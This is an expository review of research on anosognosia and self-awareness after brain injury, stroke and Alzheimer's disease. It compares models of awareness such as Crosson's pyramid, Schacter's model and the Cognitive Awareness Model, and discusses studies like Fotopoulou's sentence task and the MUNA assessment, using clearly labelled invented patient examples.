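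Most of the results they describe are like O'Keeffe's. General and online awareness did not correlate in people with bipolar disorder, Huntington's disease or aphasia. Hoerold and colleagues reported the same in 2013 for people with frontal lobe damage. But Dockree and colleagues found in 2015 that brain-injured patients who overestimated their abilities in daily life also tended to miss their errors in laboratory tasks. As in O'Keeffe's study, the two measures were very different, which should have made a link harder to find.

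Lahav and colleagues also found a positive correlation in a 2014 study of how well students judged their own handwriting. It was one of only two studies in the review that assessed general and online awareness of the same activity. Because the participants were students rather than brain-injured patients, the result is only weak evidence about the pyramid itself. But it suggests that some other studies may have found no correlation because they assessed the two kinds of awareness on different activities. A person's answer about managing household bills may not predict how many errors he notices while pressing a button in a laboratory, even if his general and online awareness agree within each activity.

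Researchers also disagree about which measures assess general awareness and which assess online awareness. In a study of people with HIV, Fazeli and colleagues counted the accuracy of participants' predictions as part of general awareness, while others count it as online awareness. In the Self-Regulation Skills Interview, patients describe how they foresee and recognise problems, but they are not doing a task at the time. Some studies use the interview to measure online awareness, although on Toglia and Kirk's definition it measures stored knowledge, since a patient who can describe very well how he would notice a mistake may still not notice one when he makes it.

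The clinical groups seem at first to show a double dissociation. In the review, people with multiple sclerosis or bipolar disorder had more trouble with general awareness, while people with brain trauma, stroke or dementia had more trouble with online awareness. *The neurological implications of metacognition* describes the same pattern in brain trauma, with intellectual awareness relatively preserved and the other two kinds markedly impaired.

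The pyramid is consistent with that second pattern, since its base can survive when the upper levels are damaged. Problems mainly with general awareness are harder to reconcile with it, but the evidence for them comes from comparing averages on different scales. A group can have a worse average for knowledge than for noticing errors even if nobody in it has emergent awareness without intellectual awareness.

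Treatment studies support the dynamic model somewhat more than the pyramid. Toglia and Goverover count 13 studies in which online awareness improved at least partly, and 8 in which general awareness did. They conclude that online awareness responds more to treatment, as their model predicts. But some of the studies measured only one of the two, and many followed just a few patients. The pyramid also allows online awareness to improve first in patients who already know about their deficits.

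The review also has a built-in bias. Toglia helped to create the model, and the review left out studies that did not cite it, even if their data were relevant.

### One scale for all three levels

A single instrument would seem to solve the problem of mismatched measures. *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale* describes one, SAMAS, developed by a group at a rehabilitation hospital in Rome. A therapist scores each patient's awareness of motor, cognitive, emotional-behavioural and other problems. Each item is scored 0 if the patient recognises the difficulty spontaneously, 1 if they recognise it after a cue and 2 if they don't recognise it even then.

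Two items cover intellectual awareness, one covers emergent awareness and five cover anticipatory awareness. The anticipatory items include setting realistic goals, naming strategies and using them. The therapist asks the physiotherapist and the family how the patient behaves elsewhere, because a patient can say he expects a problem without acting on it. Sigala and colleagues give the example of someone who says he should not drive but keeps asking his relatives for the car keys.

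The Rome group tested the scale on 25 patients with severe acquired brain injury and compared the results with an experienced neuropsychologist's separate judgement. The correlations were 0.67 for intellectual awareness, 0.62 for anticipatory awareness and only 0.33 for emergent awareness. The reported p-value for emergent awareness, 0.053, matches a one-sided test, and the more usual two-sided test gives about 0.11. The scale is therefore least convincing for emergent awareness, the level that matters most to the prerequisite claim, probably in part because only one item measures it.

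Scores for the three levels also correlated strongly with one another, whereas O'Keeffe's correlations for knowledge were near zero. The patients may have differed, but so did the scoring. One therapist scored all three levels of SAMAS after getting to know the patient. A therapist who thinks a patient is generally unaware may give him poor scores on every level, which would make the levels correlate even if his awareness is uneven. Measuring related abilities with different instruments can also make them look separate. The group did not check whether two therapists would give the same patient similar scores.

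### Awareness that depends on the task

The claim that awareness varies with the activity has better support. In the studies that Toglia and Goverover review, people with multiple sclerosis were less aware of their problems with practical tasks than of those in dealing with others. In people with acquired brain injury, both anticipatory and emergent awareness were worse for complex everyday activities than for basic ones such as washing and dressing. Nagele and colleagues (2021) found that after brain trauma, general awareness did not differ between memory and executive function (planning and control of behaviour), but online awareness did. We would expect this if online awareness depends more on the task than general awareness does.

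The differences can also appear in controlled tests. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) found that people with damage at the front of the frontal lobes were poor at judging their own performance on a perceptual task, but not on a memory task.

In *Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia*, D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at a single deficit, left-side paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke. They studied 16 patients, eight of whom had anosognosia. The patients judged 20 everyday actions that were impossible for them because each needed both hands or the whole body. Half were dangerous, such as moving a large full pan off the stove, and half were safer, such as lifting a tray of glasses.

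For each action, the researchers asked "Can you do it?" four times: in an interview, just before attempting it, during the attempt and after the attempt had failed. Patients who said yes rated how well they could do it on a ten-point scale, and those who said no scored 0. Staff stopped every attempt before anyone could get hurt.

The patients with anosognosia gave lower, more realistic ratings while trying to lift the pan than in the interview or just before the attempt, and their ratings were also lower after they had failed. Having the pan in front of them did not reliably make them more realistic until they tried to lift it. The other eight patients, who knew about their paralysis from the start, showed no significant change.

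D'Imperio's study gives a reason to doubt that anticipatory and emergent awareness belong together under "online awareness". Patients' judgements just before the action resembled those in the interview and differed from those during the attempt. In O'Keeffe's study, however, anticipatory and emergent awareness correlated at 0.717. The two studies involved different deficits and tasks, so both results could be correct. Patients may base their predictions mostly on stored beliefs, especially when they have had little chance to learn from earlier attempts.

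Both groups gave lower ratings for dangerous actions than for safer ones, perhaps simply because people are more cautious about claiming that they can do something risky. Danger may have made the unaware patients more conscious of their paralysis, but that would not explain the lower ratings from patients who already knew they were paralysed. The patients with anosognosia were also more realistic about whole-body actions, such as walking, than about actions with the arms and hands.

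D'Imperio and colleagues checked whether the experience carried over to other activities. Before and after each block of ten actions, they interviewed patients more generally about their bodies and about actions not in the experiment. The patients with anosognosia improved slightly, but not significantly after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07). This result is consistent with stored beliefs changing slowly but, with only eight patients, also with no change at all.

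The pyramid can accommodate differences between deficits, since Crosson's group applied it to one deficit at a time. Differences between tasks that involve the same deficit are harder to fit. If the electrician notices memory lapses at work but not in the shop, he has no single level of emergent awareness for memory. A fair test of the prerequisite claim therefore has to assess the levels for the same deficit in the same kind of task.

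### Data that would decide

A test of the hierarchy would start with a large group of patients who all have, say, a memory deficit. The researchers would first set a standard for each kind of awareness. One assessor would then ask each patient about their memory for shopping and similar errands. A second assessor, who did not know the answers, would watch the patient on an errand and record whether they noticed their lapses. The researchers would then count the patients who had emergent awareness alone.

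That number would not be exactly zero even if the pyramid were correct, because tests make mistakes. Suppose that 40% of patients truly have both kinds of awareness, 30% have only intellectual awareness and 30% have neither, as the prerequisite claim allows. If each test misclassifies one patient in ten, the share who appear to have emergent awareness alone is:

(0.40 × 0.1 × 0.9) + (0.30 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.30 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.066

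If the two kinds of awareness were equally common but unrelated, the same tests would put about 14% of patients in that cell. In a study of O'Keeffe's size, this is a difference between two patients and four, which could easily be chance. With 200 patients, the difference would be between 13 and 29, and the researchers could tell the two possibilities apart. They would also need to retest some patients to find out how often the tests were wrong.

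A few well-documented individuals could also test the hierarchy. If a test wrongly records a patient as lacking intellectual awareness one time in ten, and its errors are independent, the chance of three such errors in a row is one in a thousand. A patient who denied any memory problem on three occasions, but noticed his lapses each time, would therefore be strong evidence against the pyramid. Stroke patients who deny their paralysis until they try to move are the most obvious candidates. D'Imperio's ratings don't establish whether these patients contradict the pyramid, because a patient can lower his rating from 9 to 5 without admitting that he is paralysed.

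Following patients over time would test the order of recovery, but only two of the 27 studies that Toglia and Goverover grouped under general and online awareness followed patients in this way. Researchers could assess patients every week from soon after the injury and record when each one first noticed a lapse and first said that his memory was bad. If noticing usually came first, intellectual awareness could not be a prerequisite for it.

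## Explicit and implicit awareness

Some patients deny a deficit but behave as if they know about it. Suppose a nurse asks the retired teacher, who says her left arm is fine, to lift a wide tray of glasses. If she expects her left hand to take the left end, her right hand should go to the right end, and the tray will tip. Instead, she puts her right hand under the middle and lifts the tray safely. When the nurse asks how she did it, she says she used both hands.

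Explicit awareness is knowledge of a deficit that the person can report, while implicit awareness is knowledge that shows in behaviour or mental processing but not in report. The evidence for explicit awareness is what the patient says, or communicates on purpose in some other way, such as by marking a rating scale. The evidence for implicit awareness is an effect of the deficit, for example on where the patient puts her hand or how long she takes to respond, that would not occur unless her brain had registered the deficit in some form.

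The distinction between explicit and implicit awareness applies at all three levels of the pyramid, which differ mainly in when the awareness arises. At each level, a researcher can look at what the patient says or what she does.

| When | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Away from any task | Says that her left arm is paralysed | Responds unusually slowly to sentences about paralysis |
| Before a task | Says that she can't lift the tray with both hands | Puts her right hand under the middle of the tray |
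| During a task | Says, as the tray tips, that her left hand isn't helping | Slides her right hand to the middle as the tray tips, without comment |

Intellectual awareness fits only in the top-left cell, because it means being able to say that a function is impaired.

The two schemes can classify the same patient differently. The teacher's answers suggest that she has none of the three kinds of awareness in the pyramid. But she put her hand under the middle of the tray before she lifted it, which looks like an anticipatory compensation, and Crosson's group thought that such compensation required all three kinds. The other scheme simply describes her as having implicit awareness without explicit awareness. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, used hand placement as a sign of implicit awareness and found it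 in five of 12 patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia.

### Schacter's model

Psychologists had already found that people with other disorders could know things they could not report. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces, even those of their families. Tranel and Damasio tested a patient whose skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose more for familiar faces than for strangers', although none seemed familiar to the patient. In *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness* (1990), Schacter offered a model of how this could happen.

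In the model, separate modules process words, spatial information and other kinds of knowledge. Each module can influence speech and movement directly, but a person becomes aware of its information only if its output activates a shared "conscious awareness system". Memories of recent events reach awareness in the same way. Skills and habits have no link to the system, so people can use them without being able to describe them.

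Knowledge without report arises when damage cuts the link between one module and the awareness system but spares the module's links to speech and movement. In the prosopagnosic patient, the module would still process familiar faces differently from strangers' faces, and familiar faces would still affect sweating, but the patient would not experience them as familiar. Damage to the module itself would remove both the experience of familiarity and the effect on sweating. Damage to the awareness system would make the patient unaware of every kind of information.

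Schacter warned against assuming a disconnection whenever behaviour and report disagree, because they may depend on different information. Suppose a man with amnesia reads the word "table" in a list and later completes "tab" as "table", but does not remember the list. He can complete the word if "table" comes to mind easily, but to remember the list he needs to know when and where he saw it. If he has lost only the information about time and place, he will show this pattern even if nothing is wrong with his awareness system. Schacter argued that to demonstrate a disconnection in amnesia, researchers would have to find intact implicit knowledge of the time and place. Nobody had yet done so. He thought that research on faces provided the strongest evidence of a disconnection.

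He also distinguished being unaware of one's knowledge from being unaware of one's deficit. K.C., a man with severe amnesia after a head injury, learned to program a computer, though at each session he did not know he had ever used one. Yet he seemed well aware that his memory was bad.

A disconnection could cause both problems. The awareness system responds to strong output from a module, so it receives much the same input from a disconnected module as from a healthy module at rest. If a damaged module is also disconnected, the patient gets no sign that anything is wrong. Schacter therefore predicted that patients whose implicit knowledge results from a disconnection would also be poorly aware of their deficit, but he had no clear cases to test this on.

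The model leaves a good deal unexplained. Schacter called the awareness system a "convenient shorthand" and did not claim to know how it makes information conscious. The model also does not explain why the teacher fails to learn about her paralysis from seeing her arm or from what the doctor tells her. A module that seems to be at rest would explain why she does not know about her paralysis, but not why she puts her hand under the middle of the tray. Some other part of her brain must have registered the paralysis, and that information must also have failed to reach her awareness. The model allows for this but does not identify where the information is or why she is not aware of it.

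### Slower responses to sentences about paralysis

*Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues, 2010) reports the best-known experiment on implicit awareness of paralysis. The experiment used sentences to test 14 patients with left-side paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke. Seven had anosognosia, and the other seven knew they were paralysed.

In the implicit task, patients had to complete each sentence with an unrelated word. In an invented example, a patient who heard "Since her illness she cannot move her left…" would have to suppress "arm" and say something like "lemon". Some sentences were about paralysis, some were about other negative subjects, and some were neutral. The researchers expected the emotional content of the paralysis-related sentences to slow patients' responses if they had some unconscious knowledge of their paralysis.

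Neutral sentences provided a baseline for each patient's general speed, and the other negative sentences showed how much unpleasant content in general slowed the patient. Suppose that a patient takes 3.0 seconds on neutral sentences, 3.4 on other negative sentences and 4.2 on sentences about paralysis:

slowing for other negative themes = 3.4 − 3.0 = 0.4 seconds

slowing for paralysis = 4.2 − 3.0 = 1.2 seconds

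extra slowing for paralysis = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 seconds

In the explicit task, patients rated how relevant the same sentences were to themselves. They did this "on a different occasion", according to *Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (2010), an announcement from King's College London, where the researchers worked.

The patients with anosognosia showed significantly more of this extra slowing than the aware patients, yet they denied that the sentences about paralysis applied to them. When the researchers analysed the seven patients individually, six showed significantly more extra slowing than the aware group. Because the sample was small, a 95% confidence interval for the share of such patients who would show this pattern runs from 42% to nearly 100%.

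Fotopoulou and colleagues also found that the patients with anosognosia differed from the aware patients mainly in having damage to the front part of the insula (a region of cortex folded deep inside the brain), lower motor areas, the basal ganglia, limbic structures and deep white matter. The one patient with anosognosia but no sign of implicit awareness had more damage to the cortex, mostly in the frontal lobe but also in the parietal and occipital lobes.

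They explain these results in terms of "re-representation". On this account, the brain can register a failed movement and store information about it without the patient becoming aware of the paralysis. For explicit awareness, the insula has to represent that information again in a form that is emotionally significant and about oneself, possibly with help from limbic areas and the basal ganglia. If this second step fails, the information can still slow a response, but the patient still believes she can move.

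In this account, as in Schacter's model, information can influence behaviour without reaching awareness. The account also proposes what has to happen to the information for it to reach awareness, and roughly where in the brain, and the lesion data fit that proposal. Vocat and colleagues also linked more severe anosognosia soon after a stroke to damage to the front of the insula and to nearby structures just beneath the cortex. But these findings connect the insula with explicit unawareness and do not show that it re-represents anything. Only one patient with anosognosia in Fotopoulou's study lacked implicit awareness, so its lesion data are weak evidence about which damage removes implicit awareness as well. Moro and colleagues found that seven of their 12 patients lacked implicit awareness, and linked its absence to damage in the white matter in front of the basal ganglia.

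An earlier study had found a similar effect with single words. Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007), in *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, measured how words related to paralysis affected how quickly patients responded in an attention test. Such words made patients without anosognosia respond faster and patients with anosognosia respond more slowly. Nardone and colleagues took the slowing as evidence of implicit awareness. They thought the patients with anosognosia had learned new associations with words about disability and were repressing them.

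### What patients do with their hands

Behaviour can provide more direct evidence than response times. Cocchini and colleagues (2010) gave patients everyday tasks that people usually do with two hands but can do with one if they change their approach, such as lifting a tray. A patient who denies her paralysis might also avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb, but avoidance is harder to interpret, because a patient who never tries to get out of bed may be tired or following a nurse's instructions. A good one-handed technique is also ambiguous some weeks after a stroke. The teacher may have learned through practice where to hold a tray, much as K.C. learned to use a computer, without knowing why she needs to hold it there. Researchers have looked for similar adjustments in people with dementia, for example in *Eliciting Implicit Awareness in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*.

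Some behaviour suggests that patients lack even implicit awareness. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines tend to become oval. Beccherle and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Garbarini's group asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the healthy hand and circles with the paralysed one. The paralysed hand did not move, but the lines still became oval. Apparently, the patients' brains were still planning movements for the paralysed hand, and those plans affected the healthy hand as they would in someone without paralysis. A patient could therefore show implicit awareness on a sentence task but not when drawing.

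### The Motor Unawareness Assessment

The largest study to measure both forms of awareness is Moro, Besharati and colleagues' *The Motor Unawareness Assessment (MUNA)*, published in 2021. They recruited 131 patients and analysed data from 100. Most of the others had not answered enough of the questions. Of the 100, 48 had anosognosia according to the usual interviews.

Only three of the 40 items measure implicit awareness. The patient has to lift a tray of glasses, open a book at a given page and put a glove on the left hand. The examiner watches without asking for comment and gives higher scores for poorer awareness. A patient scores 0 for promptly using one hand or another suitable technique, such as pulling the glove on with the teeth. Using one hand after some hesitation scores 1, and trying to use both hands and failing scores 2.

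A patient who openly acknowledges paralysis can also score 0 on these items, so a low score is evidence of implicit awareness, as defined here, only if the patient denies the paralysis.

Moro and colleagues used principal component analysis to find which items were correlated. Explicit and implicit awareness formed two of the five components. Problems on the other three were about equally common in patients with and without anosognosia.

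Principal component analysis finds weighted sums of the items that account for as much of the variation between patients as possible. A small example shows how separate components arise. Imagine a test with two spoken questions and two practical tasks. Scores on the two questions correlate at 0.6, and so do scores on the two tasks, but any question and any task correlate at only 0.2. If each item has a variance of 1, the two largest components have variances of:

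1 + 0.6 + (2 × 0.2) = 2.0

1 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.2) = 1.2

The larger component reflects how well a patient does on the whole test, and the smaller one reflects the difference between questions and tasks. A common rule is to keep components with a variance above 1, so a researcher would keep both. The researcher can then "rotate" them so that one corresponds to the questions and the other to the tasks. If questions and tasks correlated at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the second variance would fall to 0.6 and the researcher would keep only one component. (Moro and colleagues decided how many to keep by comparing their data with random data.)

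The analysis can show that a single total score would hide differences between patients, but it can't show why the items group together. The three items in the implicit component are also the only ones that an examiner scores by watching the patient handle objects. They might group together because they measure implicit awareness, or because clumsiness affects all three. The explicit component has the same problem. It combines questions about the limbs and everyday activities with questions that patients answered after trying to move, which Moro and colleagues consider a measure of emergent awareness. Intellectual and emergent awareness may be closely related, or the two sets of questions may group together only because patients answered both in words.

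The number of patients with each combination of problems is more informative. The table counts all 100, using the assessment's own cut-offs.

| | Behaviour fits the paralysis | Behaviour does not fit the paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Answers acknowledge the paralysis | 37 | 15 |
| Answers do not acknowledge it | **17** | 31 |

The 17 patients in bold resemble the teacher with her tray. The 15 in the opposite cell give adequate answers but reach for objects as if they had two working hands. Eleven of them had passed the usual interviews, and they may be at particular risk of accidents because nobody has reason to think they are unaware.

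Moro and colleagues report that the explicit and implicit components did not correlate. In the table, however, the two kinds of problem are somewhat correlated (0.36). 31 patients had both problems, compared with about 22 expected if the problems were unrelated. Some of this correlation may come from the cut-offs, which Moro and colleagues chose to separate patients with anosognosia from the rest.

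The cut-off for implicit awareness is also very low. A score of 1 out of 6 counts as a problem, so a patient who hesitates once over the glove fails. Poor scores were also associated with personal neglect, a failure to attend to one side of the body. Some of the 15 patients may therefore know that they are paralysed but have trouble organising the movement.

### Other explanations

Some researchers think that these patients know about their paralysis at some level and are protecting themselves from the knowledge. *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness* argues that psychological defence is one of the causes of anosognosia, citing implicit awareness, changes in awareness over time and the effects of psychotherapy. Gainotti notes that some of Babinski's patients had feared paralysis for years, yet seemed indifferent once they were paralysed. Fotopoulou said that her findings had implications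 for how people can forget things "selectively, purposefully, yet unconsciously".

The response times are consistent with such a defence, but they do not show that patients have a motive, because a patient would also respond slowly if brain damage had kept the information from reaching awareness. Other evidence suggests that motivation is not enough to explain anosognosia. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, point out that a purely motivational theory cannot properly explain why anosognosia is more common after right-hemisphere strokes. Patients may also readily acknowledge other problems, such as back pain or a hernia. Some studies have found depression to be as common in patients with anosognosia as in those without it. Moro and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients with anosognosia became more aware of their paralysis after researchers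 induced negative emotions. If patients were denying the paralysis to avoid distress, one might expect the opposite. Defence could still be a contributing cause in some patients.

Another possibility is that the patients have weak explicit knowledge. The teacher might suspect that something is wrong with her arm but not feel sure enough to say so. On the simplest version of this account, awareness varies along one scale, and greater awareness means a slower response to sentences about paralysis. The aware patients in Fotopoulou's study should then have slowed down the most, but the patients with anosognosia did. It may be, though, that people who have accepted their paralysis are used to the subject, and that it disturbs only those who are beginning to suspect the truth. Asking patients how confident they are in their denials would help test this.

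Patients' answers also fluctuate. Beccherle and colleagues note that a patient may answer appropriately and become unaware again a few moments later. Schacter played golf with a man with early Alzheimer's disease who could not remember where he had just putted and said that his memory must be "a complete mess". A few minutes later, the man had forgotten the incident and said that he had only a slight problem. Fotopoulou's patients did the sentence task and the ratings on different occasions, so some of them might have known about their paralysis during the sentence task but not during the ratings. But if they had been fully aware during the sentence task, they should have performed like the aware patients, and they did not. Researchers could resolve most of this uncertainty by asking about the paralysis immediately before and after the sentences.

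The indirect tests may just be more sensitive to the same knowledge. A little knowledge might be enough to slow a response or guide a hand, while a patient would need much more to say "I am paralysed". This would explain the 17 patients in bold in the table, but not the other 15. If they knew enough to answer correctly, they should have known more than enough to guide their hands. However, this objection depends on the three behavioural items, which are weak evidence because the cut-off is low.

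Schacter's work on memory suggests a better test. With Cooper and Delaney, he showed healthy people drawings of unfamiliar objects. Some people judged whether each object faced left or right, and others thought of a real object that it resembled. The second task improved explicit memory, with people later recognising 88% of the objects instead of 69%. But it reduced implicit memory, measured by how much better people judged whether an object could exist in three dimensions if they had seen it before. That benefit fell from 12 percentage points to a non-significant 3. A difference in sensitivity cannot easily explain why one kind of memory improved while the other got worse. The equivalent for anosognosia would be a treatment that makes patients more willing to acknowledge their paralysis but less likely to adapt their movements to it, or the reverse.

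Finally, the sentences might have slowed patients because they were upsetting, whether or not the patients had any knowledge of their paralysis. Fotopoulou and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the sentences about paralysis with other negative sentences and by giving the same sentences to aware patients, so general sensitivity to unpleasant subjects cannot explain the result. But paralysis may be an especially sensitive subject for someone who keeps hearing from doctors and relatives that she is paralysed and firmly disagrees. She could respond slowly because the subject annoys her or reminds her of those arguments. She would then know what other people believe about her arm, but not necessarily that they are right.

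Researchers could test this by finding patients whose relatives or doctors have repeatedly told them something about their health that turned out to be false, and adding sentences about it to the task. If those sentences slowed the patients as much as the ones about paralysis, slowing on the paralysis sentences would not be good evidence of implicit awareness. The tray task avoids this problem, because having argued with others about paralysis would not by itself lead a patient to put her hand under the middle of the tray.

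## The Cognitive Awareness Model

Many patients fail at the same thing day after day and still believe they can do it. Agnew and Morris proposed the Cognitive Awareness Model in 1998 to explain why this happens in Alzheimer's disease. *Anosognosia in Older People with Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease* (Ansell, 2003) cites estimates that between 20% and 80% of people with the disease are unaware of their deficits. Like Schacter's earlier model, the Cognitive Awareness Model has a system that makes information conscious, but it adds a store of beliefs about oneself and a mechanism for revising them.

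The personal database stores general beliefs about one's own abilities, such as "I'm good with names", and corresponds roughly to metacognitive knowledge in Toglia and Kirk's model. Information about current performance comes from memories of particular events. A comparator checks this information against the database. When the two do not match, it signals the metacognitive awareness system, which makes the person aware of having failed.

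The 1998 comparator dealt only with memory. Morris and Mograbi revised the model in *Anosognosia, autobiographical memory and self knowledge in Alzheimer's disease* (2013). *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)* describes the later comparators as monitoring performance on tasks in general. The revision also gives memory loss a larger role. As patients lose memories of recent events, they rely more on old, general knowledge about themselves.

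### A forgotten appointment

Take a third invented patient, a retired bookkeeper of 76 with early Alzheimer's disease. She never missed an appointment in her working life, but her memory has become unreliable. On Tuesday she should be at the dentist's at ten. She forgets, and at eleven the receptionist phones. If the bookkeeper's awareness system is intact, this is what happens:

1. She takes in what the receptionist tells her and forms a memory of it.
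2. The comparator checks the missed appointment against the personal database, which contains the belief that she does not miss appointments.
3. The two do not match, so the comparator signals the metacognitive awareness system. She realises that she has failed at something she could always do.
4. The comparator also updates the database. After a few such calls, she believes that she forgets appointments.
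5. The comparator also sends information to implicit memory, which can change her feelings and habits without her knowing why. She starts glancing at the calendar in the hall.

The model explains implicit awareness with this last step. Information about a failure can change what a person does even if it never reaches the metacognitive awareness system.

Agnew and Morris described three ways the system can break down. In mnemonic anosognosia, the comparator detects the mismatch but cannot update the database. The bookkeeper knows at the time that she has forgotten something, but later does not remember that she has a memory problem. In executive anosognosia, the comparator itself fails. She may accept that she was at home at ten o'clock, but she does not see this as a failure or a change. In primary anosognosia, the comparator works but the awareness system does not, so she is unaware of any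 deficit, in memory or anything else.

The quotations below are invented, but the pattern follows Ansell's account of the model.

| | Says on the phone | Says a week later | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact system | "I forgot. That's not like me." | "My memory is getting worse." | Writes down appointments and checks the calendar |
| Mnemonic anosognosia | "I forgot. That's not like me." | "My memory is fine." | May glance at the calendar without knowing why |
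| Executive anosognosia | "Was that today? I've been at home." | "My memory is fine." | Nothing different |
| Primary anosognosia | "I haven't forgotten anything." | "My memory is fine, and so is everything else." | May glance at the calendar without knowing why |

### What each breakdown should spare

The next table matches the three breakdowns to the levels and kinds of awareness from earlier sections. The last column follows Ansell's account. **The rest is an inference from how the model works, not a claim by Agnew, Morris or Mograbi.**

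| | Intellectual | Emergent | Anticipatory | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemonic | Lost for recent deficits | Spared | Lost, except shortly after a failure | Spared |
| Executive | Lost, unless she learns of the deficit from others | Lost | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Primary | Lost for all deficits | Lost | Lost | Spared |

Intellectual awareness depends on what the database contains. A bookkeeper with mnemonic anosognosia would still know about a limp she has had since childhood, because she formed that belief before her memory failed. Anticipatory awareness also depends on the database, since she has to use her beliefs about her memory to anticipate problems in the coming week. Sigala and colleagues instead group anticipatory awareness with emergent awareness, because both depend on executive control. Anticipatory awareness probably needs both the database and executive control.

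The exception for executive anosognosia comes from a side route in the model. Ansell explains that facts about one's performance may bypass the comparator and pass from memories of events into general knowledge, but without any judgement that anything has got worse. This could describe the electrician when he has only intellectual awareness, perhaps because his wife keeps telling him that his memory is bad.

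A patient with mnemonic anosognosia may notice each lapse but otherwise believe that her memory is fine. She then has emergent awareness without intellectual awareness, which the pyramid rules out, so such cases bear on the dispute about the hierarchy. Anyone looking for these patients would have to ask about their memory well before or well after a lapse, because for a few minutes afterwards they may have both kinds of awareness.

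The retired teacher does not fit any of the three types. She denies her paralysis right after failing to touch the doctor's hand, so her problem is not mnemonic. She puts her hand under the middle of the tray, so her problem is not executive either. A patient with primary anosognosia should be unaware of all her deficits, but many people who deny a paralysis readily admit to other problems. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, define primary anosognosia more loosely, as a breakdown in connections that disrupts either the flow of information up to awareness or its control from above. This definition could cover the teacher if the broken connections carry only information about movement.

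### A test with word lists

In *Mnemonic anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, Ansell and Bucks (2006) presented their study as the first direct test of the model. The participants were 18 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 18 healthy older people. Each saw three lists of ten words, one word at a time. Before and after seeing each list, they predicted how many words they would recall. They then tried to recall the words and rated whether they had done better or worse than expected. They also answered six yes-or-no questions about their memory in general before the first list, after the third and again after a 20-minute break.

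If most of the patients had mnemonic anosognosia, their awareness should have improved during the test and then faded. It did improve during the test. The patients overestimated their recall at first, but their predictions were more realistic by the third list (p = 0.03). They also reported more memory problems on the general questions (p = 0.02), so they had drawn a conclusion about their memory in general as well as about word lists.

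The evidence on fading is unclear. Ansell and Bucks concluded that patients largely kept their gains over the break, and their predictions did not change significantly (p = 0.10). On the general questions, however, the score after the break did not differ significantly from the score just before it (p = 0.22) or from the score at the start (p = 0.39). With 18 patients, that result is consistent with either keeping or losing the gain. Answers to one of the six questions, "Is your memory as good as ever?", did follow the predicted pattern. After the lists, as many patients as relatives reported a problem, and after the break the patients' answers returned to their original level.

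Twenty minutes may also be too short. The patients spent the break with the researcher who had just tested them, and her presence may have reminded them of how they had done. Lenzoni and colleagues cite a study with a one-hour delay, after which patients' estimates of their own performance were as inaccurate as before the test. This is better evidence for mnemonic anosognosia, although the two studies may also differ in other ways.

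The model also predicts that patients who remain unaware throughout will have the worst executive functions. Ansell's data offer some support for this. On a clock-drawing test, patients who stayed unaware throughout did worst on average, and those who were unaware at first but improved did best, though these groups were too small for statistical tests. Executive function did not differ significantly between the nine patients whose general answers changed by at least two points and the nine whose answers did not (p = 0.25). The second group included some patients who had been aware all along, which may have hidden a real difference.

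### The petrified self

If the database no longer changes, the patient's picture of herself becomes increasingly outdated. *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (2009) introduced the name "petrified self" for this. Patients cannot add new information about themselves because the disease damages the parts of the brain that form new memories. But they keep a core of old knowledge about who they are, which no longer depends on those parts. The bookkeeper still describes herself as someone who never misses an appointment, which was true twenty years ago.

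Ten years later, Lenzoni and colleagues reviewed the evidence for both parts. Most studies of how patients remember their own lives find that older memories survive better than recent ones. Patients retain general facts about their past, as opposed to memories of particular events, especially well. In one comparison, patients with Alzheimer's disease knew these facts about their distant past as well as healthy people did. A few studies found no advantage for older memories, perhaps because they used an interview that collects only a small number of memories across many periods of life.

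Other studies suggest that patients do not learn about themselves from experience. In two of them, patients judged their own performance much the same whether or not they received feedback. In another, training improved both patients' memory and their judgements about it, but they still overestimated how much they would remember. Patients also tend to imagine their future around the same themes as their past. Lenzoni and colleagues suggest that patients may imagine their future using an old self-image and so fail to appreciate how their condition will affect them. This would impair anticipatory awareness (see the table of inferences).

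These findings fit the idea of a petrified self, but most of them do not test it directly. A patient who remembers their thirties better than last year does not necessarily judge their present abilities by what they could do in their thirties. A more direct test would compare patients' current descriptions of themselves with relatives' descriptions of them before the illness. The two should match closely if the self-image is frozen, but not if patients are simply boastful or careless about answering.

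An inability to remember recent events is not enough to produce anosognosia. Schacter's patient K.C. seemed to know that his memory was bad, and Ansell notes that people with pure amnesia generally know about their deficit, even when it is severe. Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease must therefore involve either a specific failure of the link between the comparator and the database or some further problem, such as poor monitoring. Two studies in Lenzoni's review found that patients were poor at judging whether they would remember, or had remembered, individual items, although they could predict their overall score fairly well or revise their prediction sensibly. Emergent awareness in Alzheimer's disease may therefore be only partly spared.

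The metaphor applies to what people say about themselves when asked. Lenzoni and colleagues stress that it does not describe people who are "dead inside" or unable to change. Other aspects of the self, such as awareness of one's body, may survive into the last stages of the disease. In one study, people with mild dementia could still tell a connected life story from memory, and they were more concerned than healthy people about whether they were still the same person.

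### Implicit awareness in dementia

If the comparator has a route to implicit memory, some patients should react to their failures without acknowledging them. *Eliciting Implicit Awareness in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment* cites a study that provides some evidence for this. Patients with Alzheimer's disease reacted emotionally to failing at a task, both in their facial expressions and in the feelings they reported, although they were less aware of how badly they had done.

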